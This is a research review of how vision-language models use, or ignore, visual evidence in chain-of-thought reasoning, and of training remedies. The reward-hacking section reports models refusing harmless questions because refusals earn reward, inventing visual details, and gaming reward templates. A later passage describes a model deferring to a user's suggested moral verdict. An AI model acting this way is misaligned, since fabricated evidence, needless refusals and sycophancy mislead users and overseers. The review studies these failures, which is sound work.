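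Many of the original crops were also poor. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, could answer the V\* questions correctly from the crops alone in 59% of cases for DeepEyes and 41% for Pixel-Reasoner. Replacing one useless crop with another shouldn't change the answer, so some of the small effects reflect bad zooming rather than a failure to use a good crop.

DeepEyes usually answered correctly even after the words were edited to include a mistake. Its accuracy on V\* fell from about 89% before the edit to 76% after it. These scores don't distinguish the cases where it pointed out the mistake from those where it didn't mention it.

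### A false statement against the video

If a model keeps using the video as it reasons, it should detect when its own text contradicts the video. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts*, tested this on 100 short videos with five models of seven to eight billion parameters. They took chains of thought that agreed with the correct answer and changed one object, attribute or relation in an early step. GPT-4o generated false but plausible replacements, and the researchers used the one to which the tested model assigned the highest probability. The model then continued from the altered text.

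A larger language model sorted the continuations. In the table, the error is a wrong object in the first step, and the figures are percentages.

| | Correct answer | Adopted the error | Ignored it silently | Corrected it openly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keye-Preview-8B | 36 | 90 | 7 | 3 |
| Keye-1.5-8B | 50 | 92 | 7 | 1 |
| LongVILA-R1-7B | 41 | 82 | 16 | 2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 42 | 76 | 22 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 79 | 21 | 0 |

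Wrong attributes misled the models less often, but the models rarely corrected errors openly, with rates never above 7% for any model, kind of error or step. Some models invented visual details to justify the planted object. Zhu and colleagues call the tendency to follow planted errors "textual inertia".

They also write that most of the correct answers came from silently ignoring the error, but their figures don't support this for every model. Keye-1.5 answered correctly in 50% of cases, though only 8% of its continuations ignored or corrected the error. One possible reason is that a wrong detail doesn't always affect the answer. For example, misreporting the car's colour wouldn't change an answer about its width. The scoring could also explain the gap, because the researchers sampled three continuations per question and took the majority behaviour, but may have counted the answer as correct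 if any of the three was right.

Errors planted later reduced accuracy less. LongVILA's accuracy with a wrong object was 41% when the error was in the first step and 71% when it was in the third. Zhu and colleagues think the correct earlier steps helped the model, which would mean it was relying on text again. A late error also has fewer steps left to affect.

The researchers also tested the effect of repetition by removing one occurrence of the false word on small subsets where it appeared twice. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then adopted a wrong object in the second step 74.1% of the time, down from 96.3%. It ignored the error more often but almost never pointed it out.

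These results concern small models and errors that the researchers chose to be tempting. They show that such a model often follows its own text even when the video contradicts it, so a longer chain gives it more text to follow. Zhu and colleagues got better results without retraining the model. They interrupted it when it seemed uncertain, showed it the relevant frames again, and replaced the mistaken text with a short corrected summary.

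### Visual thinking drift

Written reasoning can lead a model away from the video even when nobody has planted an error in it. In one clip, a hand bends a piece of paper. Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote that the paper was already bent and that the hand seemed about to straighten it, then chose "straightening" as its answer. The model's argument is orderly, but it starts from something the video doesn't show. Luo, Xue and colleagues (2025) call this visual thinking drift in *When Thinking Drifts*.

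The researchers asked models the same questions twice, once for an immediate answer and once for reasoning followed by an answer. The table gives scores on ten video benchmarks.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, direct | With reasoning | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, direct | With reasoning | GPT-4o, direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVBench | 62.8 | 57.4 | 63.6 | 59.8 | 62.9 | 65.1 |
| Video-MME | 55.9 | 53.2 | 59.2 | 54.7 | 68.7 | 67.0 |
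| VideoMMMU | 41.7 | 33.8 | 47.3 | 47.8 | 56.7 | 65.0 |
| MMVU | 59.5 | 53.6 | 64.2 | 60.5 | 75.5 | 78.9 |
| VideoHallucer | 44.8 | 40.4 | 51.8 | 44.1 | 61.8 | 63.4 |
| EventHallusion | 54.9 | 49.9 | 64.5 | 67.3 | 83.9 | 83.6 |
| VSI-Bench | 30.1 | 25.4 | 32.3 | 31.4 | 27.8 | 45.3 |
| TempCompass | 67.3 | 59.8 | 73.7 | 71.3 | 77.8 | 79.3 |
| TVBench | 45.2 | 47.2 | 52.2 | 49.9 | 55.1 | 60.9 |
| Vinoground (group score) | 6.0 | 5.8 | 14.8 | 12.8 | 23.8 | 23.6 |

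Reasoning lowered the smaller Qwen model's score on nine benchmarks and the larger one's on eight. It raised GPT-4o's score on seven, with by far the largest gain on VSI-Bench, which tests spatial reasoning. The effect therefore depends on the model, and it also depends on the type of question. Within MVBench, reasoning hurt on quick perceptual questions, such as whether the scene changes, and helped with counting movements or actions.

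The prompt may have contributed. It asked the models to think aloud with expressions such as "Hmm" and "wait", which could lengthen a chain without adding any observation of the video.

#### The Bayesian explanation

Luo, Xue and colleagues explain drift by treating the chain of thought as a hidden variable between the video and the answer. Let v be the video, q the question, c the chain and a the answer. A direct reply comes from the distribution p(a | q, v). With reasoning, the model first draws a chain from p(c | q, v) and then an answer from p(a | c, q, v). The joint probability is

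p(c, a | q, v) = p(c | q, v) × p(a | c, q, v)

The model writes c one word at a time, and each word depends on those before it. Luo, Xue and colleagues describe the probability of the next word as proportional to

exp(language score + visual score)

The language score reflects which words usually follow the text so far, and the visual score reflects the video. They argue that the language score has far more influence, and that this influence grows as the model pays more attention to its own lengthening text. Once the model has written that a man is holding a red ball, it assumes the ball is there in every later step, whether or not the video shows one.

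They add a calculation about length. If each of T steps is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance that the whole chain is free of errors is

(1 − ε)^T ≈ 1 − Tε

when Tε is small. With an error rate of 1%, a chain of 20 steps has an 82% chance of being free of errors, and a chain of 100 steps has a 37% chance.

This account fits the results of Zhu and colleagues, but it would also predict losses in cases where written steps often help. The calculation applies equally to written mathematics, where long chains often help, and to GPT-4o, for which the table mostly shows gains. It leaves out the benefits of breaking a problem into parts and assumes that a model never corrects a mistake.

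Another of their findings points to chance as a large part of the problem. They drew 20 chains for each question and took the most common answer, which raised accuracy for every model in most cases. In the notation above, the 20 answers are a sample from

Σ p(c | q, v) × p(a | c, q, v)

where the sum runs over all possible chains. Voting picks out the most probable answer under this sum, so it can't remove an error that most chains share. The improvement therefore suggests that many of the errors came from unlucky individual chains, and not from a bias that the model shows every time.

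### Leading a model through the measurement

QuantiPhy allows a more specific test, because its questions have a known method of solution. Li and colleagues divided the method into four questions and asked them in turn. For the yellow car, they would be:

1. How long is the car in pixels?
2. What is the relationship between pixels and metres?
3. How wide is the car in pixels?
4. How wide is the car in metres?

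They added each numerical reply to the next prompt and scored only the last reply. If a model gave no usable number at some step, they left that step out of the later prompts. The table compares the results on the 161 two-dimensional questions with the scores for direct answers and for answers without the video.

| | Direct | Four steps | Without video |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 56.1 | 27.7 | 39.0 |
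| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9 | 49.8 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.8 | 22.4 | 36.1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 47.5 | 39.5 | 44.3 |
| GPT-5 | 34.2 | 53.7 | 50.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.4 | 25.9 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.1 | 23.1 | 37.2 |

Of the 21 models, 18 did worse with the four steps. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the small model Fuyu-8B did better, though Claude gained only half a point. GPT-5 gained 19.5 points, but its new score is only 2.9 points above its score without the video, so the steps may only have fixed whatever went wrong when it answered directly, rather than helped it measure.

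Li and colleagues attribute the losses to early errors that carried through to the answer. This is a rival to the idea that models ignore their reasoning, because an error can carry through only if the model uses the step that contains it. The scores favour error propagation for at least some models. If ChatGPT-5.1 had ignored its pixel measurements and guessed typical sizes, it should have scored about 39, as it did without the video. It scored 27.7. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B also fell well below their scores without the video, so the intermediate numbers probably pulled their answers away from reasonable guesses. (Replies that failed for other reasons could have the same effect.)

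Splitting up the calculation can also create errors that a single chain would avoid. If a model measures the car on a half-size copy of the frame, it gets a length of 67.5 pixels and a width of 29. The ratio is unchanged, so the answer is still 2.44 m. But if it measures the length at half size in one reply and the width at full size in another, it gets 58/67.5 × 5.67 m, or 4.87 m, which scores zero. The second question can also cause an error, because the scale could be given as 0.042 metres per pixel or 23.8 pixels per metre. A model that gives 23.8 and later multiplies by it gets a width of 1,380 m.

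A tester could separate the two explanations by supplying the correct pixel measurements. If the model then answers 2.44 m, it can do the conversion, and its earlier failure came from measuring badly. If it still answers 1.8 m, it is not using the steps. The tester could also check whether each final answer equals the width in pixels that the model reported multiplied by the scale it reported. If so, the reasoning led to the answer, even if the measurements were wrong.

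### Where reasoning helps

More recent results are mixed, much like those for GPT-4o and the Qwen models. *Video-MME-v2* (2026) compares models with their thinking mode on and off. Thinking raised Qwen3.5-122B's score by 3.8 points without subtitles and by 5.8 points with them, but lowered KimiVL-16B's score by 3.3 points in both conditions. Qwen3.5-122B's larger gain with subtitles suggests that reasoning helps more when some of the evidence is already in words. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) also reports that the effect of reasoning depends on the task and is marginal or negative on some tests of perception.

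Reasoning may help more if the model returns to the visual evidence as it writes. *VTI-CoT* (2026) describes a model that alternates between visual and written steps. The model outperformed one that reasoned only in writing on every benchmark tested, even when both had the same training data. *Video-FLAIR* (2026) instead trains a model to choose a direct answer, brief reasoning or long reasoning for each question.

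Reasoning could raise accuracy by helping a model use the video or by making it better at guessing, so higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the model used the video more. Running the blind test with and without reasoning would help separate these effects. If reasoning raises the score only when the model has the video, better guessing from the text is an unlikely explanation.

Another way to check is to change the evidence. In *New Evidence, Same Choice* (2026), a model sees an image of one physical measurement, such as how far a sliding block coasted, and must either answer a question about a new trial or choose the cheapest further experiment that would settle it. Across six open models, brief reasoning led the models to change their choice more often. But the best model chose correctly for both images in only 5.9% of pairs, and further tests showed errors in reading the measurements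 and in the calculations.

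## How training teaches a model to ignore or use the evidence

Developers often improve a model's reasoning through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts each question several times, a program checks each final answer against the known answer, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The program doesn't check how the model reached an answer, so a correct guess gets the same reward as a correct measurement.

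Suppose the question about the yellow car's width is in the training set, and any answer within 10% of 2.43 m counts as correct. In five attempts, the model measures the car twice and answers 2.44 m, multiplies the stated length by a remembered ratio once and answers 2.27 m, and says 1.8 m twice. One common reward gives half a point for a correct answer and half a point for the required format, so the attempts earn 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. A widely used training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), then gives each attempt a weight:

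(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.245, so the first three attempts each get a weight of +0.82 and the last two each get −1.22. Training therefore reinforces the attempt that used a remembered ratio as strongly as the two that used measurements. If the video is blurred and the model's measurements are often wrong, while its remembered ratios are usually right, training will make the model measure less.

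### Training without images

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a model's improvement comes from the images in its training set. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems for 100 steps. In separate runs, each problem came with its real diagram, a text description of the diagram, no diagram, or a plain grey picture. The untrained model solved 17.5% of the test problems with their diagrams and 6.8% without them. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

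| Training problems came with | Gain, tested with diagrams | Share of the real-diagram gain | Gain, tested without diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real diagrams | +23.8 | 100% | +3.6 |
| Text descriptions | +17.1 | 72% | +3.7 |
| No diagrams | +13.7 | 57% | +4.4 |
| Grey pictures | +12.5 | 52% | +3.2 |

Training without visual information produced more than half of the improvement. For the 7-billion-parameter version, training on grey pictures produced 78% of the improvement (95% interval: 64% to 92%).

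Most of the models' improvement disappeared when the test problems came without diagrams, so they had not simply learned to guess answers from the text. They probably got better at working through a geometry problem after reading the diagram, a skill that text alone can train. Learning the answer format explains little of the gain, because the models trained without diagrams still made just over half of the full gain on the 497 problems where the untrained model already gave a readable answer. A higher score after training on images is therefore poor evidence that a model learned to see better, though the experiment doesn't show that blind training makes a model ignore images.

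Tests of narrower skills support this. Training with real diagrams raised the model's accuracy at reading a marked value on a plot by 14.3 points, and training with grey pictures raised it by 13.8. Accuracy at finding a named point rose by only 1.8 points with real diagrams and fell by 2.8 with grey pictures.

Longer training made the model worse at finding named points. Ye and colleagues did two 400-step runs with real diagrams, in which they also trained the part of the model that processes images. Accuracy on geometry problems rose from 17.5% to 43.6% in one run and 45.3% in the other, but accuracy at finding named points ended at about 41%, below the untrained model's 45.5%. In ordinary training, however, real diagrams improved the larger model's accuracy at finding named points by 3.5 percentage points.

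### Making the image necessary

Ye and colleagues propose a rule for choosing training questions, which they call visual resolvability. A correct answer must require the image, and the model must already succeed some of the time. The second condition follows from the way GRPO works: if all five attempts earn the same reward, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of five contains both successes and failures with probability

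1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵

which is 94% for p = 0.5 but only 10% for p = 0.02.

The questions are about plots of labelled points. One question asks for the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate. That point is at (−1, −1) in one plot and (6, −1) in another, so the correct answers are −1 and 6. The question is worded identically for both plots, so a model that ignores them can't get both answers right. Without the images, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model answered questions like these correctly 0.3% of the time.

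Training on the plots for 100 steps raised that model's accuracy from 42.5% to 87.5% on plots with 20 points, more than any training plot had. It scored zero when the researchers replaced the test plots with grey pictures. After 30 steps, training on real plots had raised accuracy by about 32 percentage points, while training on grey pictures had barely raised it. However, it is unsurprising that training on grey pictures failed, because a model that almost never succeeds without the image has almost no successes to learn from.

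The caption experiment avoids this problem. Ye and colleagues kept the images and the reward but added a written description of each plot to the prompt, so the model could get the answer from the text. Within 30 steps it answered 97% to 99% of the training questions correctly, so it had plenty of correct answers to learn from. But its accuracy on images alone rose by only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 points when it was trained without the descriptions. This is the best evidence in the study that a model learns less from an image when it can get the reward without it.

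Accuracy also rose from 76.8% to 94.8% on an older test of finding named points, but it changed by at most 5.3 percentage points on tests in other visual formats. Training only on plots lowered accuracy on ordinary visual questions from the untrained model's 50.9% to 41.9%. Training on a mixture of one third plots and two thirds ordinary questions avoided this loss and kept more than 80% of the gain on 20-point plots.

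Developers could use a blind test before training to find questions that require the image.

### Rewards that check the wrong thing

In RLVR the reward at least depends on a correct answer. Some automated rewards check only easier things, such as keywords or format, and a model can then earn more reward while getting worse at the task. This is called reward hacking. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three types in models that read images:

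- **Decision hacking.** The model refuses harmless questions because refusals earn reward.
- **Evidence hacking.** The model mentions or invents visual details to earn credit for evidence. In one example, it answers a question about a chart correctly but makes up what the chart shows.
- **Reward-form hacking.** The model settles on a template that earns a high reward for any input.

They trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes on questions about images, including some questions that a model should refuse to answer. A larger model then judged which replies were hacks. The table gives the percentage of replies judged to be hacks under three rewards, by number of parameters.

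| Reward based on | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the reply | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Also keywords from the correct answer | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Also keywords for visual evidence | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Yao and colleagues call the first reward "outcome-only", but it is cruder than the outcome-only rewards in RLVR because it favours refusals and doesn't compare the reply with a correct answer. Hacking was more common in smaller models and under cruder rewards. It also rose by 3 to 9 points for questions on the border between safe and unsafe.

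The rate of hacking also depended on the training algorithm. In a stress test, the researchers rewarded one exact refusal phrase and penalised every other reply. With GRPO, 48% to 53% of replies were hacks, compared with 67% to 68% with RLOO. With DAPO, the rate was 67.2% for the smallest model but 45.5% for the 8-billion-parameter one.

Adding a keyword check for visual evidence increased hacking at every model size, probably because a model can pass the check by naming objects without looking at them properly. On chart questions, a vision-language model judged the evidence instead, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that an evidence check helps only if it is reliable. This is plausible, but they tried the two checks on different tasks. The model that judged evidence during chart training also graded hacking elsewhere in the study, so the trained model may partly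 have learned to satisfy that judge.

### Penalising answers that survive shuffling

Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, tried to discourage guessing by testing each answer during training. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model answered every question twice, once with the original video and once with the frames in random order. Its reward was

r = r_base − λh, where r_base = 0.9a + 0.1f

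Here a is 1 if the model's answer for the original video is correct, and f is 1 if the format is right. The penalty term h is 1 if the answer is correct and stays the same after shuffling, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Xu measured the habit with 640 five-option questions about the order or progression of events, none of them in the training set. The invariance score is the share of answers that stay the same when the frames are shuffled. Random answering would score about 0.2. Without the penalty, the score was 0.75 to 0.78 for the first 16 steps, rose sharply between steps 16 and 24, and levelled off at about 0.91. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve. Even before the rise, three quarters of the model's answers stayed the same after shuffling, although Xu describes the model at that stage as genuinely sensitive to the video.

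The next table gives the results after the scores levelled off. The last two columns follow from the others by subtraction.

| λ | Invariance score | Accuracy | Correct and unchanged (h) | Correct and changed | Wrong and changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.35 |

Accuracy fell by less than the invariance score. Xu suggests that the penalty removed points the model had earned by guessing and left a substantial number of answers based on the video. The last two columns make this less convincing. Between λ = 0 and λ = 2, the share of answers that changed under shuffling rose by 43 percentage points, but 30 of those points came from wrong answers to the original video and only 13 from correct ones.

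#### Why the penalty can reward mistakes

The reward formula may explain much of this. Assuming the format is right, the possible rewards are:

| Answer to the original video | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, changes after shuffling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, unchanged after shuffling | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At any λ above 0.9, a wrong answer earns more than a correct one that the model also gives when the frames are shuffled. Suppose the question is what a man does after he puts down his guitar, and drinking from a cup is the only option shown in the video. A careful viewer could choose it even with the frames shuffled. At λ = 1, the model earns nothing for this answer but 0.1 for a wrong one. The penalty therefore discourages correct answers to questions that don't depend on frame order, even if the model used the whole video. A model could also get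 the full reward by recognising shuffled footage and switching to another option.

The invariance score can't rule out these explanations, because it uses the same shuffling as the penalty. A lower score shows that the model learned what it was rewarded for. Better evidence that the model was using the video would come from a different test, such as removing the video, or playing clips backwards when this changes the correct answer.

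#### Early and late penalties

Xu also tested whether the penalty's timing matters by applying λ = 1 for 50 steps at different points in the otherwise unpenalized run. The invariance score fell to 0.60 when the penalty started before the sharp rise, and to between 0.74 and 0.78 when it started during the rise. When the penalty started afterwards, the score was between 0.78 and 0.88. Xu concludes that an early penalty prevents the habit and a late one is much less able to undo it.

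Another of Xu's runs complicates this conclusion. With λ = 1 from the first step, the score still climbed to about 0.89 before falling to 0.67, all within 150 steps. The early penalty didn't prevent the habit in that run, but it later reversed it. The late penalty might also have worked if it had run for more than 50 steps. Xu also did only one run for each starting point.

Rewarding a model for consistent answers can also teach it a shortcut. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) have a language model answer a problem, change a premise and answer again, then undo the change and answer a third time. The first and third answers should agree, so training can reward agreement without knowing the correct answer. But a model that can see its first answer may learn just to repeat it. Lin and colleagues warn of this and recommend stopping training early, or running the three steps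 separately where the risk matters more.

### What other remedies improve

Other remedies target different links between the evidence, the written reasoning and the answer.

| | Method | Main improvement | On tests unlike the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Train answers to scale with the supplied number | Use of the number | Smaller improvement on QuantiPhy |
| Zhao and colleagues | Train on pairs of ordinary and contrary videos | Descriptions and verdicts | Close to guessing on another physics test |
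| Luo, Xue and colleagues | Reward reasoning that uses listed visual details | Accuracy when the model reasons | Mostly small gains over direct answers |
| Hase and Potts | Reward reasoning that predicts other answers | Honesty about hints | Works on new datasets, but not for hints against an answer |
| He and colleagues | Measure in a reconstructed scene | Accuracy and measurements that people can check | Accuracy unknown |

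#### Making answers follow the supplied number

Tan and colleagues train a model to follow the supplied number without giving it any correct answers. They ask the model a question with the true number, then multiply that number by a factor and train the model to multiply its own answer by the same factor. For example, if the model outputs a width of 2 m for a car 5.67 m long, its training target for a car 28.35 m long is a width of 10 m.

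They applied this to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, using 338 questions about simulated videos. On a type of simulated scene not used in training, the median response slope rose from 0.66 to 0.94, and mean relative accuracy, averaged over five scales, rose from 20.8 to 30.0. The improvement also held at scales not used in training. On QuantiPhy, which has real footage and more varied scenes, the slope rose from 0.33 to 0.57 and the average score from 17.1 to 23.4. Training on the simulator's exact answers, rescaled in the same way, gave slightly better results on QuantiPhy, with a slope of 0.69 and a score of 23.9.

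Varying the number in training affected the slope more than having correct answers did. On the simulated scenes, training on exact answers lowered the slope to 0.18 without rescaling, but raised it to 0.92 when the researchers rescaled the number and the answer together. When they rescaled the number but kept the model's original answer as the target, the slope fell to 0.06. The paired plots used by Ye and colleagues similarly vary the evidence and change the correct answer with it.

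This method improves the model's use of the supplied number but not necessarily its use of the video. If the model's first answer was a remembered car width, training teaches it to rescale that width. The method also gives no feedback on the written reasoning, because it uses only the final answers.

#### Training on contrary videos

Zhao and colleagues vary the video instead. Their method, PhyAR, fine-tunes a model on the 660 PriorPair pairs not reserved for testing. The model trains on both videos in a pair at the same time and learns to describe what happens, explain it and then give a verdict. Training raised the share of test pairs in which InternVL2.5-8B judged both videos correctly from 13.1% to 45.8%. For VideoLLaMA3-7B, the share rose from 13.7% to 41.7%.

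After training, the share of InternVL's descriptions that contained the decisive fact also rose, from 7% to 31% for impossible events and from 37% to 66% for counter-intuitive ones. The trained model correctly rejected 56 of the 127 impossible videos, but its descriptions of 22 of those 56 lacked the decisive fact. It may have detected signs of editing in those 22 videos, or become more willing to call any video impossible.

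Results on IntPhys2, a physics test with different synthetic scenes, suggest that the model became more willing to say "impossible". Its accuracy on impossible videos rose from 6.9% to 56.7%, while its accuracy on possible ones fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. Overall accuracy rose only from 50.2% to 51.1%, and guessing would score 50%. VideoLLaMA3 reached 52.3%. The reduction in bias carried over to the new test, as Zhao and colleagues say, but the models had learned very little that helped them tell possible videos from impossible ones there.

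#### Rewarding the written reasoning

Luo, Xue and colleagues designed the Visual Evidence Reward to counter visual thinking drift. Before training, a large vision-language model receives each video with its question and correct answer, and lists visual details that support the answer. During training, a language model judges whether the chain of thought used the listed details. If it judges that they were used, a correct answer earns an extra 0.3 in reward.

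They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on written reasoning and then trained it with this reward. Across ten video benchmarks, the trained model scored about 4 points higher on average than the original model did when it reasoned before answering. But it scored less than 2 points higher on average than the original model did when it answered directly, and on six of the ten benchmarks that difference was smaller than 1 point. Most of the improvement therefore recovered accuracy that the original model had lost by reasoning first.

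The judge never sees the video, so it can't catch errors in the list. In one example, the list included the way someone was holding an electric device as evidence that it was switched on. The reward may make chains of thought more accurate, but a model can mention the right details without using them to reach its answer.

Hase and Potts train a model to explain accurately how it reaches its answers by rewarding chains of thought that let a second model predict its answers to altered questions. The first model also rewrites its own misleading chains to provide better training examples. Before the first model was trained, the second model detected only 12% of the cases in which a planted hint changed the answer on a set of logic questions. Afterwards it detected 87%, with fewer than 3% false alarms.

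A trained model may still follow a hint. In one example, a user asks whether it was morally unacceptable to eat a husband's doughnut, and suggests that the answer is no. The trained model writes that "yes" would be the usual judgement but that it will adjust its response to match the user's view, and answers "no". The original model also answered "no", but without admitting that the hint had influenced it.

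The improvement carried over to three other datasets, where a score that combines detections and false alarms rose by 28 to 47 points. But for hints against a particular answer, that score rose only from 53% to 57%. Separate training on more general changes to the question, such as replacing "most" with "least", improved predictions by only about 2 points, and training on hints did not help with these changes. Rescaling the supplied number in a QuantiPhy question is more like these general changes than like a planted hint, so the method might help less there. Hase and Potts tested the method only on text.

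#### Measuring outside the model

The SceneRuler system of He and colleagues uses GPT-6.1 Sol, without retraining it, to select the objects a scene needs and the laws that govern their motion. A separate program then fits the objects' sizes, positions and speeds to their outlines in the video, using the supplied number to set the scale.

The program also reports whether the evidence is enough to determine the requested quantity. It was enough for 47 of the 158 QuantiPhy questions. On those 47, the reconstruction's values scored 74.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol's final answers scored 78.1. On the other 111, the final answers scored 67.9. A user can therefore tell which answers have a reliable measurement behind them and inspect it. But GPT-6.1 Sol can still override the reconstruction, so a good final score doesn't show that the answer came from the measurement.

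SceneRuler's lead of 8.5 points over Gemini 4 Carbon probably overstates the benefit of reconstruction. The two systems use different models, and the main comparison doesn't include GPT-6.1 Sol answering alone. Gemini 4 Carbon also left 11 questions unanswered, which were scored as zero. If it had done as well on those as on the rest, the lead would have been about 4 points. He and colleagues also ran SceneRuler on 27 videos from outside QuantiPhy, but those videos have no known answers to score it against.
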